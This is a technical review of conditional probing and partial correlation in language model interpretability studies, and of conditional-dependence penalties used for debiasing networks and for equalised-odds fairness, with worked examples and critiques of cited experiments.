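Researchers who study language models usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property B from the representation R. To measure what R adds to a baseline L, they often train one probe on R and another on L, then subtract the scores. This difference can be misleading. For example, if B is whether a word is a noun or a verb and L is the word's identity, L usually determines B. A representation that encoded only the exceptions would then score worse than L, even though it contains exactly the information that L lacks.

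Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives L and R together, and the other receives L with zeros in place of R. The difference between their scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to B\mid L) = H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid L) - H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid L,R).$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is a chosen family of probes, such as all linear classifiers. $H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid L)$ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any probe in the family can achieve when predicting B from L, and $H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid L,R)$ is the lowest when predicting B from both L and R.

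The measure depends only on the partial correlation if B is a single number and the probes predict a normal distribution with a linear mean and a constant variance. It then equals $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$, where r is the partial correlation, or the partial multiple correlation if R has many units. A partial correlation of 0.25 corresponds to 0.047 bits.

Conditional probing measures information that the chosen probes can use, so it can be positive even when R and B are conditionally independent given L. Suppose L is standard normal, B records whether L² exceeds 1, and R = L². Once L is known, R adds no information about B. But a linear probe can predict B from R and not from L, so the measure is positive. Hewitt and colleagues want this behaviour because they consider it useful for a layer to make information easier to read. When L is a one-hot label, a linear classifier can represent any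 relationship between L and B, so the measure is zero under conditional independence.

A partial correlation of zero doesn't prove conditional independence either. In the example with two coins, R equals B in one class and 1 − B in the other. A linear classifier with L and R as separate inputs predicts B no better than guessing, but a probe that can also use the product of L and R predicts B perfectly, a gain of one bit.

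Hewitt and colleagues tested two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. The baseline was each model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. For parts of speech, the simple difference was 0.20 bits for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, the simple difference for parts of speech fell in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer fades, while information from context persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

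*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the direction of prediction by reconstructing the representation from several features at once. It then leaves one feature, B, out and measures how much the error grows. For a single unit and a linear model, adding B back removes a fraction of the error equal to the squared partial correlation between the unit and B, given the other features.

### Holding length fixed

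Length often confounds studies of language models. *The First Token Knows* (2026) examines a confidence score based on the first token of a model's answer. Wrong answers tend to be longer and to have lower confidence, so confidence would correlate with length even if length had no influence. The study therefore calculates the partial correlation between confidence and answer length given whether the answer is correct. Correctness has only two values, so the linear adjustment is exact. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation shrinks from −0.16 to −0.02 for a Llama model and from −0.13 to −0.03 for a Mistral model. On TriviaQA, another question set, the partial correlation is still about −0.18 for both models, so correctness doesn't fully explain the relationship between confidence and length there.

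In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) controlled for length to test whether a sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, indicates how many separate statements the sentence makes. They trained linear probes on 5,062 Wikipedia sentences and compared the predictions with human counts for 539 others. The number of tokens alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human counts, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. After adjustment for the number of tokens, the correlations between the probes' predictions and the human counts were between 0.40 and 0.49, with all 95 per cent bootstrap intervals above 0.3.

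Li and colleagues also report an adjusted correlation of −0.04 for the number of tokens itself. Adjusting a variable for itself leaves no residual, so this figure is either a rounding error or a sign that the adjustment was incomplete. Their second check avoids the problem by comparing only sentences with the same number of tokens. Among 2,341 such pairs with different counts, the probes ranked 67 to 71 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50. The intervals for these figures are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap resampled pairs even though each sentence can appear in many of them.

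The paper also describes a pilot study that the authors retracted. The pilot used only 48 sentences, far fewer than the embedding's dimensions, and gave an adjusted correlation of 0.14 for an encoder from 2021 and 0.58 for a modern one. In the full study, the 2021 encoder had the highest value of the three encoders, 0.49. Part of the pilot's preprocessing used the evaluation sentences, so the probe could in effect memorise their counts, which adjusting for length does not correct.

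Other studies adjust a language model's hidden states (its internal representations) before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88 from the unadjusted hidden states and 0.66 from prompt length alone. To remove the linear effect of length, the study regresses each of 2,560 dimensions on prompt length in the training data and subtracts the predicted value. Adjusting only the hidden states (R) is enough, because their residuals have the same covariance with the outcome (B) whether or not B is adjusted too. If both the hidden states and the success rate are curved functions of length, however, a linear probe can still use the information about length that the linear regression misses.

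*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a riskier adjustment for a probe that detects specious research methods in a source. It fits a regression that predicts length from the hidden states, then removes the direction defined by the regression weights. The probe's average AUC on new subject areas falls from 0.92 to 0.79, and the paper interprets the performance that remains as information beyond length. But removing this direction may not remove all information about length. Suppose one unit equals length plus noise and a second unit equals the noise alone. The best prediction of length is the first unit minus the second. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two units, which is still correlated with length. The probe may therefore still use length to reach some of its 0.79 AUC.

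### Holding difficulty and frequency fixed

A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct may only be detecting which questions are easy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe reads the hidden states after 48 tokens, before the model outputs its answer. It gave the correct answer the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval from 64 to 83 per cent. A baseline that used token probabilities and features of the question reached 52 per cent.

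A simple classifier that saw only the words of the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75 per cent. The hidden states thus contain information about correctness beyond the question's difficulty, but all of it may be just as easy to read from the text. A test of conditional independence given the question and the text could not settle this, because the model computes its hidden states from those tokens alone. Only a measure of usable information, such as conditional probing, can show whether the hidden states add anything to the text.

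*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning instead of hidden states. It generates 16 solutions to each question, subtracts the question's average from both correctness and each measure of the text, and correlates the residuals. The result is the partial correlation given a one-hot code for the question. Of the three measures tested, the share of failed steps correlated most strongly with correctness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) correlates the separation of hidden states with how easily the model can be steered, adjusting for the dataset or the layer in the same way.

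Word frequency is harder to separate from meaning. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) compared distances between the input embeddings of 40 German nouns with differences in people's ratings of how concrete the nouns are. It used partial correlations to separate concreteness from word frequency, length and similarity of spelling. The distances were related to both concreteness and frequency in four of the five models, but to length and spelling instead in GPT-2. The 40 nouns form 780 pairs, but each noun appears in 39 of them, so a p-value that treats the pairs as independent is too small. Shuffling the nouns instead of the pairs avoids this error.

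*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's accuracy on questions about an entity, such as a person or place, is more closely related to how often the training data mention that entity or to how often they contain the particular name used in the question. The two frequencies are correlated, so the study calculates the partial correlation of each with accuracy given the other. When the question used the standard name, the partial correlation was positive for entity frequency and typically near zero or negative for name frequency.

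## Penalising dependence given the label during training

A measure of dependence can also serve as part of a network's training objective, so that the network pays a price for carrying information about B beyond what the label implies. Reimers and colleagues call this conditional adversarial debiasing. Training minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \beta\cdot D(R,B\mid L),$$

where the task loss is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability, D is a measure of dependence given the label, and β sets the price. Someone has to record B for every training image, but the finished network doesn't need it.

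### The training loop

Any of the measures in this report can serve as D if small changes in the network's weights change it smoothly. With maximal partial correlation, f and g are themselves small networks, and training alternates between two opposing goals:

1. Draw a batch of images with their values of L and B.
2. Calculate R, f(R) and g(B). Subtract the class means from f(R) and g(B), and correlate the residuals. Call the result J.
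3. Adjust the weights of f and g slightly to raise J.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights slightly to lower the task loss plus βJ.
5. Repeat with a new batch, and discard f and g at the end.

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, describe this loop in detail for plain maximal correlation, where step 2 subtracts the overall mean instead of class means. They also let the gradients pass through the batch's means and variances, which prevents oscillation. When they raised the penalty weight β from 0 to 125 in an artificial insurance example, the maximal correlation between the predicted cost and the policyholder's age fell from 0.62 to 0.05, and the mean squared error rose from 1,229 to 1,938.

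During training, f and g must adapt quickly enough to track changes in the classifier. If the classifier reverses the sign of its dependence on colour, J falls from, say, +0.5 to −0.5 for the current f and g, which looks like a large improvement until f adapts. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes five steps with the transformations for every step with the predictor.

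### What the theorem proves

Reimers and colleagues justify conditioning on the label with the linear model from the first section, in which L = ζS, B = αS + noise, and the optimal classifier outputs R = ζS. A penalty on plain dependence punishes this classifier, because its covariance with B is not zero. For the covariance of the residuals, they calculate

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,B)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}
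=\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S)-\frac{\zeta^2\mathrm{Var}(S)\cdot\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\zeta^2\mathrm{Var}(S)}=0.$$

The two terms cancel because R equals L for every image. The residual of R is always zero, so conditional independence holds trivially, and it would hold in a nonlinear model too. (The partial correlation itself is 0/0, but the covariance in the numerator is zero.)

The proof relies on the label determining the signal. Suppose instead that the label is a noisy measurement of the signal, L = S + e, where S has variance 1 and e has variance 1/4. Let B be S plus noise with variance 1. The best prediction of L from the image is still R = S, which ignores B. But S still has variance 0.2 given L, and this variation appears in both R and B. Their partial correlation is 0.2/√(0.2 × 1.2), or about 0.41, so the penalty would count against the best predictor.

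A yes-or-no label causes the same problem for a layer or score that represents severity, as in the X-ray example. If the label has no noise, penalising the final yes-or-no prediction is harmless, because that prediction can equal the label. Penalising the prediction is therefore safer than penalising an inner layer, unless the label is as detailed as the signal.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimal classifier. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) point out that a network with a constant output also satisfies conditional independence, and only the task loss rules out such a network. They add that debiasing, like testing, is generally impossible if the label determines B.

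### Crosses and squares

Reimers and colleagues tested the penalty on the green crosses and violet squares described earlier, using 600 training images of eight by eight pixels. In the test images, shape and colour were unrelated. One task was to recognise the shape, with colour as B, and the other was to recognise the colour, with shape as B. The classifier had two convolutional layers and two dense layers, and each result is an average over 100 random initialisations.

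An ordinary network classified 81.9 per cent of the test images correctly in the shape task and 79.1 per cent in the colour task. With maximal partial correlation as a penalty, accuracy was 85.4 per cent for shape and 86.7 per cent for colour. The standard errors are between one and two points, so the gain is clear for colour but could be due to chance for shape. The best of four earlier debiasing methods reached 77.1 per cent for shape and 83.7 per cent for colour.

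To find out where the gain came from, they repeated the experiment with and without conditioning on the label. The next table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Dependence penalised | Shape, ignoring the label | Shape, given the label | Colour, ignoring the label | Colour, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| HSIC | 74.4 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 86.8 |
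| Correlation of f(R) and B | 74.7 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
| Correlation of f(R) and g(B) | 75.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

In the last two rows, conditioning on the label raises accuracy by 5.4 to 9.7 points, and searching over g as well as f raises it by 1.0 to 3.7. The standard error of each difference is about two points, so the evidence for conditioning is much stronger than the evidence for searching over g.

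Some of the differences in the table may be due to the training settings, which also varied. In the shape task, the two correlation penalties that do not condition on the label were used with a weight of 1 for 1,000 passes through the data, while the two that do were used with a weight of 1/16 for 30 passes. But conditioning still helped when the settings were identical, as they were for the last row of the colour task, where it added 6.0 points, and for mutual information in both tasks.

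One of the four earlier methods trains an adversary to predict B from both R and L. The classifier cannot change L, so it can only hinder the adversary by removing the dependence between R and B given the label. Yet the method scored 74.7 and 75.0 per cent, worse than no penalty. Using the right criterion doesn't guarantee a good result if the optimisation works badly.

Reimers and colleagues also tuned their own method on validation images in which shape and colour were unrelated, but used published settings, where available, for the earlier methods. Such tuning requires unbiased images, and someone who had enough of them could train on them directly.

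### Cats and dogs at eleven levels of bias

The experiment with photographs used a ResNet-18, training sets of 2,469 images and a conditional version of HSIC as the penalty. The first column gives the share of dogs with dark fur, which is also the share of cats with light fur. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are averages of three runs on test images in which colour doesn't predict species.

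| Dark dogs, light cats | No penalty | HSIC ignoring the label | HSIC given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 30 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| 40 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 60 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| 70 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| 80 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| 90 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

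At the eight biased levels where colour varies within the classes, networks trained with the conditional penalty score on average 2.6 points higher than those trained with the unconditional penalty, but only 0.9 points higher than ordinary networks. About two thirds of the 2.6-point difference arises because the unconditional penalty makes the network worse than no penalty.

The penalty also recovers little of the performance lost to bias. With 10 per cent dark dogs, the ordinary network loses 5.9 points relative to balanced data, and the penalty recovers 0.1 of them. With 90 per cent, the network loses 8.6 points and the penalty recovers 1.8.

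Reimers and colleagues report that the ordinary network's accuracy lay outside their method's 95 per cent confidence interval at six levels of bias. With only three runs, the interval should extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. The ordinary network's accuracy lies outside this wider interval at four of the six levels.

### Equalised odds

The same condition appears in research on algorithmic fairness. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed that a prediction $R$ should be independent of a person's group $B$ given the true outcome $L$, or $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$. They called this equalised odds. For yes-or-no predictions, it requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Demographic parity requires $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B$, without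 conditioning on the outcome.

The first classifier of cats and dogs in this report satisfies equalised odds, and the second satisfies demographic parity. When groups differ in their outcomes, a useful classifier can't satisfy both. If equalised odds holds for a yes-or-no prediction, the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by

$$\bigl[P(L=1\mid B=1)-P(L=1\mid B=0)\bigr]\times(\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}).$$

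For the first classifier this is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the gap between 74 and 26 per cent found earlier.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that a representation independent of the group within each class guarantees equalised odds for every prediction computed from it alone, at any threshold. The reverse isn't true, because a yes-or-no decision at one threshold can have equal error rates across groups even when the score it is based on depends on the group within a class.

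When colour and species are unrelated, as in the test images of Reimers and colleagues, equalised odds implies demographic parity, but not the reverse. Reimers and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the two coincide on these images. Suppose there are equal numbers of bright dogs, dark dogs, bright cats and dark cats, and a network classifies as dogs 90 per cent of the bright dogs, 70 per cent of the dark dogs, 10 per cent of the bright cats and 30 per cent of the dark cats. It satisfies demographic parity because it classifies half the animals of each colour as dogs, but it violates equalised odds because it makes three times as many mistakes on dark animals as on bright ones.

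Equalised odds also takes the recorded outcome as given. Reimers and colleagues mention a system that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy. Sex influences the label in this case, so their model of bias doesn't apply. Equalised odds would still allow women to receive higher predictions on average if they were absent more often.

### Penalties based on maximal correlation

Mary and colleagues, who wanted the maximal correlation within every class to stay below a tolerance, replace that constraint with a penalty that is easier to compute. For a class l, it is the chi-squared divergence

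$$\chi^2_l=\sum_{r,b}\frac{\Delta_l(r,b)^2}{P(R=r\mid L=l)\,P(B=b\mid L=l)},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the gap between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. The divergence equals the sum of the squares of all singular values of the matrix Q for that class, apart from the first, which is always 1. It is therefore at least as large as the squared maximal correlation. Squaring the gaps before adding up the classes also prevents the cancellation that maximal partial correlation allows.

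On the Adult census dataset, this penalty reduced the difference in true positive rates between two groups from 14 to 3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84 to 83 per cent. Results were weaker on small datasets. On the German credit data, the penalty reduced the difference from 47 to 25 points, whereas an earlier method for support vector machines reduced it to 5.

Lee and colleagues start from an identity for mutual information, $I(R;B\mid L)=I(R;(B,L))-I(R;L)$, and replace each term on the right with a relaxed version of maximal correlation. The penalty is therefore the difference between two quantities, each found by a separate search. Stopping the first search too early makes the penalty too small, and stopping the second too early makes it too large.

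The experiment on crime rates used transformations with a single output, which can also hide dependence on B. Suppose one unit of R equals the label L and another equals B. The largest correlation of R with the pair (B, L) is then 1, and so is its largest correlation with L alone, so the difference is zero even though R contains B. Several outputs would solve this, because the later ones could capture B. In the experiment, the method did not beat the chi-squared penalty when dependence was measured by maximal correlation, but it did slightly better when measured by conditional mutual information.

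Grari and colleagues instead aim for demographic parity and for "equalised residuals", which requires the prediction error R − L to be independent of B. Equalised residuals differs from equalised odds. Suppose a model predicts R = L/2 plus noise that is unrelated to L and B. The prediction is independent of B given L, so it satisfies equalised odds, but the error, −L/2 plus noise, depends on B whenever L does.

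### Continuous outcomes and kernel penalties

With a continuous label, a batch rarely contains two cases with the same value of L, so the penalty needs a regression on L. Since R changes after every training step, most methods have to repeat a regression of R each time, using only the cases in one batch. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid this with a measure called CIRCE. They use a version of Daudin's condition in which only the function of B needs adjustment: R and B are conditionally independent given L if and only if

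$$E\Bigl[f(R)\,\bigl(g(B,L)-E[g(B,L)\mid L]\bigr)\Bigr]=0$$

for all functions f and g with finite variance. The bracket has mean zero at every value of L, so whatever part of f(R) depends on L alone contributes nothing.

B and L don't change during training. One can therefore estimate the inner expectation once, by a kernel ridge regression on separate data, before training the network. For each batch of m cases, the penalty is then

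$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(K_R\,(K_L\odot K_B^{c})\bigr),$$

where $K_R$ and $K_L$ contain kernel scores, $K_B^c$ contains the products of the residuals from the regression, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. With Gaussian kernels, the population value is zero if and only if R and B are conditionally independent given L.

If L is a class label with the equal-or-not kernel, $K_L$ removes all pairs from different classes. CIRCE then equals the sum over classes of $p_l^2$ times the HSIC within each class, which is the quantity behind the kernel test that pairs R with L. For a continuous L, CIRCE's accuracy depends on the preliminary regression. In the favourable setting that Pogodin and colleagues analyse, the error due to the regression shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of separate cases, so halving that error takes 16 times as many cases.

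Kavak and colleagues instead use conditional distance correlation, which handles labels and tested variables of any type. Computing it directly takes memory proportional to the cube of the batch size, which they reduce to the square. Their penalties matched or beat other methods on six datasets. They warn that the penalty covers only the variables in B, so a network can still rely on an unrecorded common cause.

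Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, propose a penalty for two groups and two outcomes. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the same distance between distributions as the kernel partial correlation. With $w_l=P(L=l\mid B=0)$, the share of outcome l in group 0, their measure is

$$\mathrm{EO}_k=\mathrm{MMD}\Bigl(\sum_l w_l\,P_{R\mid L=l,B=0}\,,\ \sum_l w_l\,P_{R\mid L=l,B=1}\Bigr).$$

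EO_k compares the groups after giving both the same mix of outcomes. It is zero whenever equalised odds holds, but it can also be zero when equalised odds fails. In the network that correctly classifies 90 per cent of bright dogs and 70 per cent of dark ones, bright fur raises the rate of "dog" predictions by 20 points among dogs and lowers it by 20 points among cats. If dogs and cats have equal weight, these differences cancel and EO_k is zero. Ni and Huo claim that minimising EO_k enforces equalised odds when group and outcome are unrelated, and this network is a counterexample. Computing the squared MMD separately for each outcome and adding the results would solve the problem.

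They also prove a bound, holding for all networks of a given type at once, on how far the squared measure in a sample can differ from its population value. This bound could in principle certify a trained network. However, with a Gaussian kernel, two equal groups and 10,000 cases, the first of its two terms is 0.31 at 95 per cent confidence, which is large for a squared measure that cannot exceed 2. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take more than nine million cases.

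### Why a small penalty is not a passed test

Reimers and colleagues tested all their trained networks for equalised odds, using HSIC, RCoT and partial correlation at the 1 per cent significance level. In the shape task, none of the 300 networks trained with a conditional penalty passed any of the three tests. In the colour task, even the ordinary networks passed almost every time, although they misclassified a fifth of the test images. In the cats and dogs task, HSIC and RCoT rejected equalised odds for every penalised network at bias levels of 10, 20, 80 and 90 per cent. The penalties may have weakened the dependence on B, but they did not remove it where the bias was strong.

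One reason is that the penalty is small. With a weight of 1/16, a partial correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.03 to the loss, so keeping a shortcut lowers the total loss whenever it reduces the task loss by more than that.

Batches are also too small to measure weak dependence. With 64 images in two classes and fixed f and g, the partial correlation in a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.13 under conditional independence. A true value of 0.1 is therefore hard to distinguish from zero in one batch, though its effect can accumulate over many batches.

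The problem is worse when some combinations of label and attribute are rare. Only 170 of the 19,237 chest radiographs described earlier show a tube but no collapsed lung. About three quarters of random batches of 32 images would contain none of these, so those batches could not be used to measure dependence on tubes among patients without a collapsed lung. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly splits the sample by both group and label when it analyses violations of equalised odds.

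As Grari and colleagues point out, the value that f and g reach is only a lower bound on the maximal correlation, at least on the training data. A small value can mean that R contains little information about B, or that f has not learned to extract it. In their results on crime data, after training for demographic parity, the dependence on the sensitive attribute in the test data was 0.36 by their neural estimate, 0.17 by a method based on random projections and 0.10 by one based on density estimates. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) avoids the search by calculating conditional mutual information directly from the predicted probabilities, added up for each combination of label and group. This works for a prediction with a few possible classes, but not for a wide inner layer.

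A low penalty on the training images may also reflect memorisation. Once a network gives every training image its correct label with near certainty, R has almost no residual for the penalty on the prediction to act on. This happens even if the network relies on colour for most animals and has memorised the exceptions. Such a network would make mistakes that depend on colour when given new images.

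An actual test therefore starts after training. One freezes the classifier and follows the step-by-step procedure given earlier, with newly fitted functions f and g. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, separate training from testing in this way. During training, an adversary tries to tell the real values of B from values permuted so as to preserve their relation to L. Afterwards, they compare the kernel partial correlation on an untouched test set with its values for permuted copies. (Their printed p-value counts the copies with a statistic no larger than the real one. For a statistic that grows with dependence, the inequality has to point the other way.)

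The test set is held-out data only if nobody uses it to choose β. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks with different values of β, all of which depend on B, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the dependence in each. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one network passes would be 99 per cent. A developer who wants to claim success should choose the network using other data and report a confidence interval for the remaining dependence.
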